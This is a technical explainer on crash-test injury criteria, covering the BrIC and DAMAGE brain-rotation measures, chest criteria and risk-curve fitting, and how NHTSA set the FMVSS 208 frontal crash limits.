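Suppose a dummy's head spins about its centre of gravity with peak velocities of 20 rad/s about the x axis, 35 about y and 25 about z. Divided by their critical values, these become 0.302, 0.620 and 0.583. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.90. The recommended risk curve for AIS 4+ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-(BrIC/1.204)^{2.84}}$$

which gives a risk of about 36%. The HIC for the same motion is zero.

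For the same spin, the risk of an AIS 2+ injury is 96%, but that figure has weaker support. The animal data covered only severe injuries, so the researchers took the spacing between AIS levels from the risk curves for HIC. This assumes that severity rises with rotation as it does with straight-line acceleration, which they acknowledge may be wrong. Their AIS 3+ curve reaches 50% risk at 0.82 times the value at which the AIS 4+ curve does. When they estimated this ratio from real crashes instead, it was between 0.46 and 0.61.

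In one check of the lower severities, a simpler version of BrIC with a single velocity closely matched data from college football. It put the 50% risk of concussion at 27.4 rad/s, compared with 28.3 rad/s in the football data. The match may be partly luck, because the football researchers had estimated their velocities from accelerations and doctors do not diagnose concussion in a standard way.

Takhounts and colleagues wanted BrIC to complement HIC, but did not propose a BrIC of 1.0 as a limit. They thought NHTSA should first study real crashes, examine possible remedies and find out what happens when engineers optimize a seat belt and airbag for HIC, BrIC or both.

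### DAMAGE and the timing of a crash

BrIC combines the peak velocities even if they occur at different times. If a head nods into an airbag and twists 100 ms later, the score is the same as if both had happened at once. Takhounts and colleagues tried using all three velocities from the same moment, but this did not improve the match with the strain in the brain model. IIHS found that timing mattered more in its own tests, where a head might hit the airbag, slide off, strike the dashboard and turn again as it rebounds. According to Mueller, BrIC overstates the effect of such a sequence.

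Researchers at the University of Virginia developed an alternative called DAMAGE, short for Diffuse Axonal Multi-Axis General Evaluation. *Evaluation of DAMAGE Algorithm in Frontal Crashes* names two Japanese automotive organizations, JAMA and JARI, as its sponsors. DAMAGE treats the brain as three masses on damped springs, one for each axis of rotation, much as the older Effective Displacement Index treated the head in straight-line motion. Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Injury Calculation* (2026), the calculation manual of the main European crash-rating programme, gives the equations:

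$$M\ddot{\delta} + C\dot{\delta} + K\delta = M\ddot{u}, \qquad DAMAGE = \beta \max_t |\delta(t)|$$

Here $\ddot{u}$ is the head's rotational acceleration about the three axes, and $\delta$ is how far the three masses move in response. The matrices $M$, $C$ and $K$ contain the masses, the damping and the stiffness of the springs. A program uses the recorded acceleration to calculate how the masses move during the crash, then multiplies their greatest combined displacement by a constant, $\beta$ = 2.99 per metre. Each mass is 1 kg, and the main springs have stiffnesses of 32,142, 23,493 and 16,935 newtons per metre. The softest is for the vertical axis, which also has the lowest critical velocity in BrIC.

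The springs help explain why velocity was a good predictor in short laboratory blows. The displacement of a mass on a spring depends on the change in velocity during a very brief jolt, but on the acceleration during a long, gradual turn. With Euro NCAP's constants, the masses would oscillate with periods of about 34 to 46 ms, and the damping nearly stops them within about 60 ms. An early nod therefore adds almost nothing to the score of a twist 100 ms later.

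DAMAGE estimates strain in a brain model, so the model's errors affect it too. *Evaluation of DAMAGE Algorithm in Frontal Crashes* reports that DAMAGE tracks that strain well but predicts more AIS 2+ brain injuries than occur in real crashes.

### Adoption by regulators and rating programmes

NHTSA developed BrIC but was slow to use it. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2015), a plan to update the US star ratings starting in 2018, records that some commenters supported adding BrIC and others opposed it until researchers knew more. The agency listed four conditions for any addition to the ratings: a known safety need, a vehicle design that could meet it, an estimate of the benefit, and an objective test. In 2023, *Evaluation of DAMAGE Algorithm in Frontal Crashes* still described BrIC as a suggestion for the US ratings.

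IIHS fitted its dummies with rotation sensors in 2012 and calculated BrIC for 150 frontal crashes. Mueller gives two reasons the institute then decided to wait. BrIC did not reliably identify the complex head motions that engineers observed in the tests, and where it did indicate a risk, the engineers often could not tell how to improve the airbag. Only the first reason is about whether BrIC measures injury correctly. The second resembles NHTSA's condition that a design that meets the need must exist, and it could keep even an accurate criterion out of a rating.

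The institute found DAMAGE more useful. The original formula represented an average man's brain, so IIHS paid for research to recalculate the tolerances for a small woman. It then scored about 800 dummies from front and side tests. In about 60 of them, DAMAGE indicated potentially harmful head motion that HIC had not captured. Mueller describes a possible remedy, a deeper airbag with a softer centre that would cradle the head instead of deflecting it. In 2025 IIHS began to record DAMAGE in its technical reports but was not yet ready to include the scores in its ratings.

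Euro NCAP has gone furthest in adopting a criterion for head rotation. In *Brain Injury Calculation*, Ellway, Sandner and colleagues (2023) explain that its working groups spent five years reviewing rotational criteria to address reversible brain injuries rated AIS 2. From January 2023, the programme applied DAMAGE to the driver dummy in a frontal test against a moving barrier. This dummy, called THOR, can take more measurements than its predecessor.

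Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026), a car loses 20% of the available head and neck points for a DAMAGE score of 0.42 and 40% for a score of 0.47. In the moving-barrier test, the head and neck account for 1.25 of the driver's 5 points, so a car can lose at most half a point for rotation. It can lose all 1.25 for a HIC of 700. However, Euro NCAP applies the HIC limits only if the head hits something hard or its acceleration exceeds 80 g. When an airbag cushions the head and the head then whips to the side, DAMAGE may be the only one of the two scores that affects the car's points.

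The limits are also fairly lenient by Euro NCAP's own estimates. On Ellway and colleagues' risk curve, a DAMAGE of 0.42 corresponds to a 50% risk of an AIS 2 brain injury, and 0.47 to about 66%. A car can therefore have a predicted risk of just under 50% without losing a point. If DAMAGE overpredicts injuries, as the comparison with real crashes suggests, the true risk is lower.

Euro NCAP also limits the calculation to the first 200 ms of the crash, and ends it earlier if the rebounding head strikes the interior with a force of more than 500 N. The programme adapted this cut-off, which HIC does not have, from its Japanese counterpart to exclude certain secondary contacts.

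Ellway and colleagues announced that a more advanced criterion, based on a full computer model of the brain, would follow in 2025, but the frontal-impact rules of July 2026 still use DAMAGE. For side impacts, Euro NCAP only collects DAMAGE scores and has not yet decided which part of the crash they should cover.

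## Chest injury and the making of a risk curve

A seat belt protects people by pressing on their chests, and in a hard crash it can break their ribs. Cadavers are more useful for studying this injury than brain injury, because a dead person's ribs also break and researchers can count the fractures in an autopsy. In the late 1990s, NHTSA used a large set of cadaver tests to compare several criteria for chest injury and draw risk curves.

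### Acceleration, deflection and the viscous criterion

One early criterion was spinal acceleration. By Newton's second law, acceleration is proportional to total force, so a sensor on the upper spine indicates how hard the belt and airbag together are stopping the body. To exclude very brief spikes, engineers use the highest acceleration that lasts at least 3 milliseconds (ms). Kleinberger and colleagues trace the common limit of 60 g to work that Stapp, Mertz and Gadd published between 1968 and 1970.

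Spinal acceleration does not show where the force acts on the chest. A belt concentrates the force in a narrow strip and an airbag spreads it out, so the same acceleration can leave the ribs intact in one car and break them in another. Chest deflection, the distance the front of the chest moves towards the spine, is more directly related to the cause of rib fractures because ribs break when they bend too far.

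Even so, a given deflection does not carry a fixed risk. In 1975 Neathery and colleagues estimated that a deflection of 76 mm from a blunt frontal blow gives a 45-year-old a 50% risk of a chest injury rated AIS 3+. In 1991 Mertz and colleagues compared dummy readings with the injuries of belted people in similar crashes, and put the risk at 95% for 76 mm and 40% for 51 mm. The dummy may account for part of the gap. Horsch and Schneider found that the chest of the Hybrid III responds realistically to impacts at 4.6 metres per second (m/s) or faster. Belts and airbags compress it at only about 2 to 3.5 m/s, and at those speeds it is probably stiffer than a person's chest. The chest of a person in the same seat would then deflect more than the dummy recorded.

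Deflection also ignores speed, which matters for soft organs. A slow squeeze gives the heart, lungs and liver time to shift and change shape, while a fast one can tear them before the ribs have moved very far. The viscous criterion (VC) multiplies the speed of compression by the amount of compression at each instant and takes the highest result:

$$VC = \max_t\left[\frac{dD(t)}{dt}\times\frac{D(t)}{D_0}\right]$$

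Here $D(t)$ is the deflection and $D_0$ is the original depth of the chest. Suppose a chest 229 mm deep has been squeezed by 46 mm, or 20%. If it is still moving inwards at 2 m/s, the product is 0.4 m/s. At 10 m/s, the product is 2.0 m/s. According to *Driver Injury from Vehicle Side Impacts*, chest injuries may be fatal when the product is 1.0 m/s or above.

*Injury and death to armored passenger-vehicle occupants and ground personnel* describes sled tests in which Lau and colleagues showed the effect of speed on the abdomen. They ran anaesthetized pigs into the lower rim of a steering wheel at 32 km/h, eight into a stiff rim and eight into a softer one that limited the force.

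| | Stiff rim | Soft rim |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of the abdomen | 42% | 34% |
| Viscous criterion | 1.82 m/s | 0.87 m/s |
| Liver injury | Critical or fatal in all 8 | Minor in 3, none in 5 |

Compression differed by about a quarter and the viscous criterion by a factor of two. Both were higher in the injured group, so an experiment with only two rims cannot establish that the viscous criterion predicts injury better than compression does. But the large difference in injury is easier to explain if speed matters.

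Researchers still use different measures for ribs and organs. *Reconstructing Real-World Vehicle Side-Impact Accidents to Computationally Investigate Far-Side Occupant Injury Risk* uses bone strain to assess rib fractures and the viscous criterion to assess soft-tissue injuries at high speed. Outside car research, the AEP-99 standard for blunt ballistic impacts uses the same criterion to check whether an artificial chest responds as it should, according to *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*.

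### The sled tests on cadavers

For their 1998 report, Kleinberger and colleagues analysed 71 frontal sled tests from three laboratories. A sled reproduces the sudden stop of a crash without destroying a car. The cadavers sat in the driver's position, and the change in speed ranged from 23 to 56 km/h. They had one of five restraint systems:

- a three-point belt
- a shoulder belt with a padded knee bolster
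- an airbag with a lap belt
- an airbag with a knee bolster
- an airbag with a three-point belt

The laboratories fixed accelerometers to the top of the thoracic spine and wrapped two instrumented bands around the chest to measure its deflection at five sites. Afterwards they X-rayed and dissected the bodies and rated each chest injury on the AIS.

The researchers then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to see how well each measurement predicted an AIS 3+ injury. In a 1999 supplement to the report, Eppinger, Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis with 63 of the tests, after carmakers objected to some of the data. The table gives the results as concordance, which is the percentage of pairs of tests with different outcomes in which the more badly injured cadaver had the higher predicted risk. Guessing would give a concordance of 50%.

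| Predictor | 1998, 71 tests | 1999, 63 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection at the upper centre of the chest | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| Greatest deflection at any of five sites | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| Greatest speed of compression | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Viscous criterion | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Spinal acceleration | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Acceleration and central deflection | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Acceleration and greatest deflection | 84.8% | 85.4% |

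Spinal acceleration predicted injury slightly better than any other single measurement, but combining it with the greatest deflection did much better. The combination's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers scored each formula on the same tests they had used to fit it. This inflates the scores of all formulas, especially those with more terms.

The sample was also a poor test of the viscous criterion, which is meant for organ injuries. Every AIS 3+ injury in it was either a rib fracture or a soft-tissue tear that accompanied one. The same problem arose when Crandall and colleagues exposed small female cadavers to airbags inflating at close range. Chest deflection correlated with injury at 0.82 and the speed of deflection at only 0.49, but none of the bodies had a soft-tissue injury of the chest. A different measure might have predicted injury best in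 a sample with more torn hearts and fewer broken ribs.

The worst predictor in the table is deflection at the centre of the chest, the only place where the Hybrid III measures it. In these tests, the centre had the greatest deflection only a quarter of the time. In some airbag tests, the rim of the steering wheel pushed into the lower chest and caused serious injuries that a central sensor would largely have missed. The spine still accelerated sharply in those tests, which is one reason that adding acceleration improved the predictions.

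The eight tests that Eppinger and colleagues removed show how much judgment goes into a data set. In four of them, the cadaver's head had hit the sun visor, so the high spinal acceleration did not come from the load on the chest. The other four, with shoulder belts, had produced AIS 5 injuries at about 33 km/h, while similar tests at higher speeds had produced milder ones. The researchers suspected that the autopsies had been reported differently. The first exclusion has a clear physical reason, but the second is harder to defend because it removes results for being surprising. The report's own table also lists one of those four tests at 47 km/h, not 33. Including or excluding the eight tests does not change which predictor is best or which is worst.

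### The Combined Thoracic Index

The researchers turned the winning pair into a single score, the Combined Thoracic Index (CTI):

$$CTI = \frac{A_{max}}{A_{int}} + \frac{D_{max}}{D_{int}}$$

$A_{max}$ is the spinal acceleration and $D_{max}$ is the chest deflection. In the 1999 version for an average-sized man, the constants $A_{int}$ and $D_{int}$ are 90 g and 103 mm. A score of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk of an AIS 3+ injury in the cadavers, which the researchers took to mean about 25% in living people.

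Kleinberger and colleagues explain why the sum should work. Acceleration indicates the total force on the torso. Deflection per unit of acceleration indicates how much of that force comes from the belt, since a belt dents the chest more than an airbag does. Suppose two cars both stop the driver's chest at 50 g. In the first, the airbag supplies most of the force and the chest deflects by 30 mm. In the second, the belt supplies more of the force and the chest deflects by 50 mm.

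| | Mostly airbag | Mostly belt |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration term | 50 / 90 = 0.56 | 50 / 90 = 0.56 |
| Deflection term | 30 / 103 = 0.29 | 50 / 103 = 0.49 |
| CTI | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Risk of AIS 3+ injury in living people | about 10% | about 31% |

Both drivers would meet the separate limits of 60 g and 63 mm that NHTSA was then proposing, but by the index the second driver's risk is three times as high. A carmaker could improve a car's score with a belt that gives way at a set force and an airbag that takes more of the load.

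Some commenters welcomed the index as more realistic. Others expected that a stricter chest requirement would push carmakers towards more aggressive airbags or softer vehicle structures. The carmakers' association, the AAMA, analysed parts of the same data and reached different conclusions. NHTSA still thought the index was the better predictor, but it saw unresolved questions about the data and left the index out of the 1999 proposal. It kept using the index to estimate the rule's benefits.

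### Injured, uninjured and censored

A risk curve starts with two values from each test. The first is the load, such as the spinal acceleration. The second is 1 if the specimen had an injury of the chosen severity or worse, and 0 if it did not. Scoring injuries this way discards much of the information about how severe they were. If the chosen severity is AIS 3, a body with thirty rib fractures and one that barely reached AIS 3 both count as 1.

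The load in the first column gives only a bound on the specimen's threshold. If a cadaver's ribs broke in a test at 60 g, they might have broken at 35 g too. If another cadaver was uninjured at 40 g, its threshold is above 40 g. Researchers can't find the exact threshold by gradually raising the load on the same body, because each test may weaken the bones. Statisticians call such data censored. For an injured specimen, the test load is an upper bound on the threshold (left-censored), and for an uninjured one it is a lower bound (right-censored).

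Eppinger and colleagues illustrated this with simulated specimens whose thresholds they knew. They drew the thresholds at random from a bell curve with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 25, in arbitrary units of force, and gave each specimen one random blow between 20 and 120. In one sample, the weakest specimen had a threshold of 11 and received a blow of 42, while the strongest could have withstood 125 and received a blow of 93. An experimenter would have recorded an injury at 42 and no injury at 93, without learning that these were the weakest and strongest specimens.

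Averaging the loads in the tests that caused injury would therefore be a mistake, because the average would rise if the laboratory chose to hit all its specimens harder.

### Fitting the curve

Logistic regression deals with censoring by estimating probabilities instead of individual thresholds. It assumes that the risk follows an S-shaped curve:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

Here $x$ is the load, $b$ sets how steeply the risk rises, and $a$ shifts the curve left or right. A program chooses $a$ and $b$ by maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable. The 1999 curve for spinal acceleration has $a = -2.05$ and $b = 0.063$, which gives a risk of 85% at 60 g and 46% at 30 g. Under this curve, an injured cadaver at 60 g contributes 0.85 to the calculation, and an uninjured one at 30 g contributes 0.54, the probability of escaping injury.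 The program multiplies the contributions from all the tests and adjusts $a$ and $b$ until the product is as large as possible.

The S-shaped curve never quite reaches zero. In the 1998 analysis, the curves for acceleration alone and for greatest deflection alone both implied a risk of roughly 20% with no load. Kleinberger and colleagues took this as a further sign that neither measurement was adequate by itself.

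Survival analysis avoids the problem. Statisticians developed it to study how long patients live or machine parts last, and in injury research load replaces time. The researcher chooses a distribution for the thresholds, written $F(x)$, which gives the proportion of people whose threshold is at or below $x$. A specimen injured at load $x$ contributes $F(x)$ to the likelihood, and one uninjured at that load contributes $1-F(x)$. If a sensor recorded the moment a bone broke, the specimen can contribute its actual threshold, which is more informative than an upper or lower bound. With only injured and uninjured results and an S-shaped logistic $F$, the calculation is identical to logistic regression. But the researcher can also choose a distribution that starts from zero, such as the Weibull distribution used for the BrIC curve. Hertz (1993) tried normal, lognormal and Weibull distributions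 on the 54 skull-fracture tests for HIC, and the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve, fitted best.

### Two data points or all of them

NHTSA and the carmakers disagreed about the fitting method as well as the data. The AAMA called the agency's statistics invalid and based its own recommendations on the Mertz–Weber method, which uses only the lowest load that caused an injury and the highest load that did not. The midpoint between these two loads becomes the average threshold, and the number of tests between them helps determine the spread. A third approach, the certainty method, estimates the risk at a given load using only specimens that broke at a lower load or survived a higher one, because their outcome at the given load is certain.

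Eppinger and colleagues compared all three on six simulated samples of 100 specimens. The true force for a 20% risk was 44.0.

| Method | Average estimate of the 20% force | True risk at the estimated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45.9 | 22% |
| Certainty method | 52.2 | 31% |
| Mertz–Weber | 52.5 | 31% |

A regulator using either of the last two methods would accept a risk of 31% while believing it to be 20%. There were only six samples, and in one of them the Mertz–Weber estimate was the closest to the truth. But the simulation should have suited that method, because the simulated thresholds followed a bell curve, as the method assumes. It does badly because it uses only two of the 100 specimens, and a single unusually weak or strong one can move the whole curve.

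The choice of statistical method can make a large difference with real data. The AAMA had proposed 8 m/s as the highest acceptable speed of chest deflection for a three-year-old child, based on tests with pigs. That speed carries a 5% risk of an AIS 4+ injury to the heart or lungs according to the Mertz–Weber method. When NHTSA's researchers analysed the same pig data with logistic regression, they estimated the risk at nearly 15%.

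### How far to trust a curve

A fitted curve is the best estimate from one sample, and another sample would give a different curve. Researchers show this uncertainty as a confidence band around the curve. Although the six simulated samples all came from the same population, the force estimated by logistic regression for a 20% risk ranged from 38 to 52. The true risk at those two forces is 14% and 31%. None of the methods was accurate with 50 specimens, but with 200 the logistic curve almost matched the true one.

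The chest curves are based on 63 tests, so they are probably quite uncertain. By comparison, NHTSA used data from 11,647 crashes, 627 of them rollovers, to update its curve for the risk of a car rolling over. Chest data are harder to collect because each test needs a donated body, a sled and an autopsy, while crashes can easily be counted from police records.

Uncertainty is a particular problem at the two ends of the curve, where laboratories tend to have few results. Regulators would like to set limits at low risks, such as 5%, but gentle tests mostly produce no injuries. Eppinger and colleagues warn that their curve for AIS 5+ chest injuries is not very reliable because it depends on a single injury of that severity.

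iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles*, a summary of an international technical report on risk curves for the THOR dummy, lists checks on the confidence interval at risks of 5%, 25% and 50%. A curve may be precise enough to use at 50% risk but too imprecise at 5%.

### From a cadaver's chest to a dummy's

At this point, the curve describes elderly cadavers wearing instrumented bands. NHTSA's researchers made three adjustments to apply it to a dummy that represents a living driver.

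They first converted the deflections to one body size by dividing each by the cadaver's chest depth and multiplying by 229 mm, the depth of an average man's chest. They then subtracted 8 mm, because the bands measured the compression of skin and flesh as well as rib movement, while a dummy's sensor measures only rib movement. The 1998 version had subtracted 6 mm.

The third adjustment, from dead to living people, changed the risk much more. Viano and colleagues had found that live animals suffered 26% fewer rib fractures than dead ones at the same deflection. Autopsies also find fractures that X-rays miss, so injuries are recorded as more severe in cadaver tests than in hospital records. The cadavers averaged 58 years old, while drivers in US frontal crashes averaged about 30. For these reasons, the researchers lowered the risk at a CTI of 1 from 50% to 25%, which in effect divides the odds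 of injury by three at every value of the index.

The evidence supports an adjustment in this direction, but the reports include no calculation that derives the 25% figure from it. The researchers compared the adjusted curve with national crash records. For belted people in the front seats, the curve predicted AIS 3+ chest injuries in 16% of severe crashes, and the rate in the records was 16 to 17%. For unbelted people, it predicted about 15%, compared with 25 to 37% in the records, so the reduction may have been too large for them.

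None of these steps corrects for the stiffness of the dummy's chest. Engineers can account for it more directly by putting a dummy through the same test as the cadaver and plotting the cadaver's injuries against the dummy's readings. The resulting curve accounts for the dummy's stiffness, so it is valid only for that type of dummy. To use the curve with another type, engineers need a transfer function, a formula that converts one dummy's readings into the other's. The THOR report covers such functions between the Hybrid III and THOR.

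### Reading a HIC of 700 off two curves

Published risks for the same score can look contradictory. IIHS, citing Mertz and colleagues (1997), puts the risk at a HIC15 of 700 at 5%. The curve that NHTSA uses for its star ratings gives about 11%:

$$P(AIS\,3+) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(HIC) - 7.45231}{0.73998}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.551. Subtracting 7.452 gives −0.901, and dividing by 0.740 gives −1.218. About 11.2% of the curve lies below that value.

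The two figures refer to different injuries. The 5% is for AIS 4+ and the 11% is for AIS 3+, which includes everything in AIS 4+ and the serious injuries just below it. A third curve, the lognormal one that Hertz fitted to the skull-fracture tests, gives the risk of a fracture rated AIS 2+:

| Injury | Risk at a HIC15 of 700 |
|---|---|
| AIS 2+ (skull fracture) | 31% |
| AIS 3+ | 11% |
| AIS 4+ | 5% |

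The figures can all be right because more severe injuries are less likely. If 100 people had impacts with this score, about 11 might have an injury of level 3 or worse, and about 5 of those 11 might have an injury of level 4 or worse. A carmaker could therefore truthfully quote a lower risk than a critic for the same score by choosing a more severe level of injury.

The curves are compatible but may still be wrong. Researchers derived them at different times, and the statistical method alone changed the risk for the pigs from 5% to nearly 15%. An error of that size would put the AIS 4+ risk above the 11% risk for AIS 3+. The AIS 4+ risk cannot be the higher of the two, so at least one of the curves would have to be wrong.

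The time window can also cause confusion. *Driver Injury from Vehicle Side Impacts* applies the same formula, with the same coefficients, to HIC36, while the star ratings use HIC15. The two scores are equal for blows shorter than 15 ms, as in all the cadaver tests behind the skull-fracture curve, but crash tests often produce longer pulses. In 328 readings that Eppinger and colleagues compared, HIC15 was typically about two thirds of HIC36, so a crash with a HIC15 of 700 would have a HIC36 of roughly 1,040. Using the HIC36 score in the formula raises the predicted risk for that crash from 11% to about 25%.

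## How the United States set its frontal crash limits

The current US limit for the head in frontal crash tests is a HIC15 of 700, a score at which about 11% of people would have an AIS 3+ head injury. NHTSA had to decide whether that risk was acceptable, since a risk curve cannot show this. It had to make similar decisions about the chest, neck and thigh for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, the US rule on protecting car occupants in a crash. The agency's proposals, the objections to them and the court rulings are public, so readers can trace who suggested most of the numbers and why.

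### The court case over the dummy

The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, only required carmakers to install seat belts. In the early 1970s, occupants wore lap belts just 20 to 30% of the time and lap and shoulder belts together just 1 to 5%. In 1971 NHTSA therefore told carmakers to protect occupants automatically by August 1975, which in practice meant airbags. In one of the required tests, a car hit a fixed barrier at 48 km/h (30 mph), and the dummies' readings had to stay within set limits.

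Under a 1966 law, a safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". Chrysler, Ford, American Motors and others argued that Standard 208 failed on all three counts. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit mostly sided with NHTSA on the first two, holding that the agency could require technology that carmakers had not yet perfected. But the court found that the dummy did not meet the law's requirement for objectivity.

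The court took "objective" to mean that identical tests must give identical results, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. NHTSA had defined the test dummy by an engineering society's recommended practice, which the society's own dummy subcommittee considered fit only as a guide. A dummy could meet the practice with a very stiff neck or a very flexible one, and the difference significantly changed the forces on the head. The construction of the head and chest could also vary enough to affect the readings, so the same car might pass with one dummy and fail with another.

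Ford's lawyers had asked about this at a meeting in July 1971, according to a letter from NHTSA to the company. The agency answered that it would not penalize a carmaker whose own tests showed compliance if the dummies were the reason its results differed from the agency's. The court called this assurance "illusory" because officials would have to judge what had caused the difference. It struck down the dummy specification and ordered NHTSA to postpone automatic protection until a reasonable time after it issued a better one.

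Judge William Miller, dissenting in part, thought that "objective" should only mean "measurable", and that NHTSA could make carmakers help to develop the test device. He warned that the ruling would indefinitely delay airbags, which promised to save lives. Congress did not order NHTSA to require airbags until 1991, but the dummy was not the only cause of the delay. Devices that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up annoyed drivers so much that in 1974 Congress banned the devices and restricted the government's freedom to amend Standard 208, according to the court in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*.

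NHTSA had already pointed out that it could legally specify every detail of a dummy in blueprints, because a dummy is a measuring instrument and not a product it regulates. In 1973 it did this for General Motors' Hybrid II dummy in Part 572 of its regulations. It later added the Hybrid III and the child dummies to the same part.

The carmakers had also argued that the dummy predicted human injury poorly. The court did not rule on this because the lack of repeatability was enough to decide the case. A dummy with repeatable results could therefore have met the court's definition of "objective" even if it predicted injury inaccurately.

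### From 1,000 to 700

The HIC limit of 1,000 goes back to Gadd's reading of the Wayne State curve. At first NHTSA set no maximum time window for the calculation. By 1986 there was a good scientific case for a short window, since volunteers had tolerated long pulses without injury. But when the agency applied a 17 ms window to existing crash test results, the failure rate fell from 46% to 35%. Eppinger and colleagues explain that NHTSA did not want to change the expected pass rate so much without also lowering the limit. It compromised on 36 ms and kept the limit at 1,000.

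In 1998 Kleinberger and colleagues recommended keeping the limit of 1,000 for adults. The carmakers' association instead suggested a limit of 700 with a 15 ms window, consistent with Canada's standard. NHTSA accepted this suggestion in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), its rule on advanced airbags. The agency judged the new limit about as strict as the old one for long pulses, and stricter for pulses shorter than about 25 ms.

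For a perfectly steady pulse, the HIC formula gives these maximum accelerations:

| Length of the pulse | HIC36 limit of 1,000 | HIC15 limit of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 132 g | 114 g |
| 15 ms | 85 g | 74 g |
| 36 ms or longer | 60 g | 74 g |

The new limit, a HIC15 of 700, is stricter than the old HIC36 limit of 1,000 for short, hard blows, which NHTSA considered especially relevant to children and small adults. It is looser for long, steady blows. Real pulses rise and fall, which brings the two limits closer together. A HIC15 of 700 typically corresponds to a HIC36 of a little over 1,000, so for most crash tests the drop from 1,000 to 700 was mainly a change of scale rather than a 30% tightening.

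### Limits for the neck, chest and thigh

The 2000 rule also covered other parts of the body. For the dummy that represents an average-sized man, the limits changed as follows:

| Measurement | Earlier limit | 2000 rule | Carmakers' request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (HIC) | 1,000 over 36 ms | 700 over 15 ms | 700 over 15 ms |
| Neck (Nij) | None in the barrier test | 1.0, plus limits on tension and compression | Nij, plus limits on tension and compression |
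| Chest deflection | 76 mm | 63 mm | 64 mm |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 60 g | Keep a separate limit |
| Force along the thigh bone | 10 kN | 10 kN | 9.1 kN |

The old chest deflection limit of 76 mm partly reflected the dummy's construction. Kleinberger and colleagues note that the Hybrid III's chest cannot compress by more than 79 mm, so regulators could not have used the dummy to test a much higher limit. The carmakers proposed 64 mm because they calculated that it gives a 5% risk of an AIS 4+ chest injury. NHTSA chose 63 mm to match the Canadian limit.

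This is the clearest case of a limit with a stated probability, but the probability is doubtful because the carmakers used the Mertz–Weber method. That method also gave 5% for the pig tests, while logistic regression gave nearly 15%.

The 60 g limit on chest acceleration is about 30 years older than the risk curve that NHTSA's researchers fitted in 1999. On that curve, which they adjusted for living people, 60 g corresponds to about a 65% risk of an AIS 3+ chest injury.

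The neck limit was new to the barrier test. Inflating airbags had killed children who were too close to them, often by injuring the neck, which can stretch and bend at the same time. The neck injury criterion, Nij, adds the two loads together:

$$N_{ij} = \frac{F_Z}{F_{int}} + \frac{M_Y}{M_{int}}$$

$F_Z$ is the force that stretches or compresses the neck, and $M_Y$ is the moment that bends it forwards or backwards. The constants $F_{int}$ and $M_{int}$ are the force and moment that would each give a score of 1 on their own. In the 1999 version for an average-sized man, they are 4,500 newtons for stretching and 125 newton-metres for bending backwards. A pull of 2,000 newtons with a backward moment of 50 newton-metres therefore scores 0.44 + 0.40 = 0.84.

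The data on neck injuries came mainly from tests in the 1980s in which General Motors and Ford inflated airbags in front of young pigs, then repeated each test with a dummy of a three-year-old child. Stretching of the neck predicted the pigs' injuries best, and adding backward bending did not improve the prediction. NHTSA included bending anyway, because engineering experience suggested that a neck fails under the combined load.

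Kleinberger and colleagues first recommended a limit of 1.4, which they matched to a 30% risk of serious injury by comparing crash tests with records of real crashes. They also asked for comments on a limit of 1.0, which carried a 15% risk. Two carmakers and a restraint maker supported 1.4 because it was more feasible, while advocacy groups wanted cautious limits for children.

In 1999 NHTSA chose a maximum neck score of 1.0 but also changed the constants used to calculate the score. The limit for stretching force alone became 4,500 N. Under the first version, 3,600 N gave a score of 1.0 and 5,040 N gave a score of 1.4. In 2000 NHTSA raised the neck limits slightly for adults in a normal seating position, after carmakers argued that tensed muscles protect the neck. The 15% risk estimate was for the first version, so it does not apply to the final limit.

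The carmakers asked NHTSA to limit the force on the thigh to 9.1 kN, which was stricter than the 10 kN the agency wanted. NHTSA kept 10 kN because it had used that figure for many years and the carmakers had not explained how they arrived at theirs. It also thought the higher limit would give designers more freedom to protect the head, neck and chest.

### The speed of the crash

The limits apply at a specified crash speed, so raising the speed makes all of them harder to meet. The main dispute in the 2000 rule was whether cars should pass the test with unbelted dummies at 48 km/h or at 40 km/h (25 mph). The faster crash involves 44% more energy. Congress had told NHTSA to improve protection for people of all sizes while minimizing the danger from airbags. By 2000, the agency credited airbags with saving about 5,300 people, most of them unbelted, but it had also confirmed that airbags had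 caused 158 deaths, including those of 92 children.

Carmakers, airbag suppliers, IIHS and the National Transportation Safety Board (a federal accident investigator) wanted a test speed of 40 km/h. They feared the higher speed would bring back more forceful airbags. IIHS said it knew of no survivable crash in which an airbag had been too weak to protect someone. It also estimated that airbags were the most likely source of the fatal injuries in about 15% of frontal-crash deaths among drivers with airbags.

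Consumer groups, including Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety, wanted a 48 km/h test. They pointed out that half of deaths in frontal crashes occur in ones more severe than that. They added that General Motors had said in the 1980s that it could pass a 40 km/h test with a softer interior and no airbag.

To find out what was feasible, NHTSA crashed 13 existing models at 48 km/h with unbelted dummies the size of an average man. Eleven met all the proposed limits. One of the other two exceeded the thigh limit, and the other recorded a chest acceleration of 61.4 g, just over the 60 g limit. The small female dummy was harder to protect. Only two of four models passed with both sizes of dummy, and in a Toyota pickup the small dummy's neck injury criterion (Nij) was 2.65.

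NHTSA estimated that 248 to 413 more people could die each year if carmakers did only the minimum required by a 40 km/h test instead of a 48 km/h test. It also found that the two tests would cost essentially the same. Although both findings supported 48 km/h, the agency chose 40 km/h as an interim rule.

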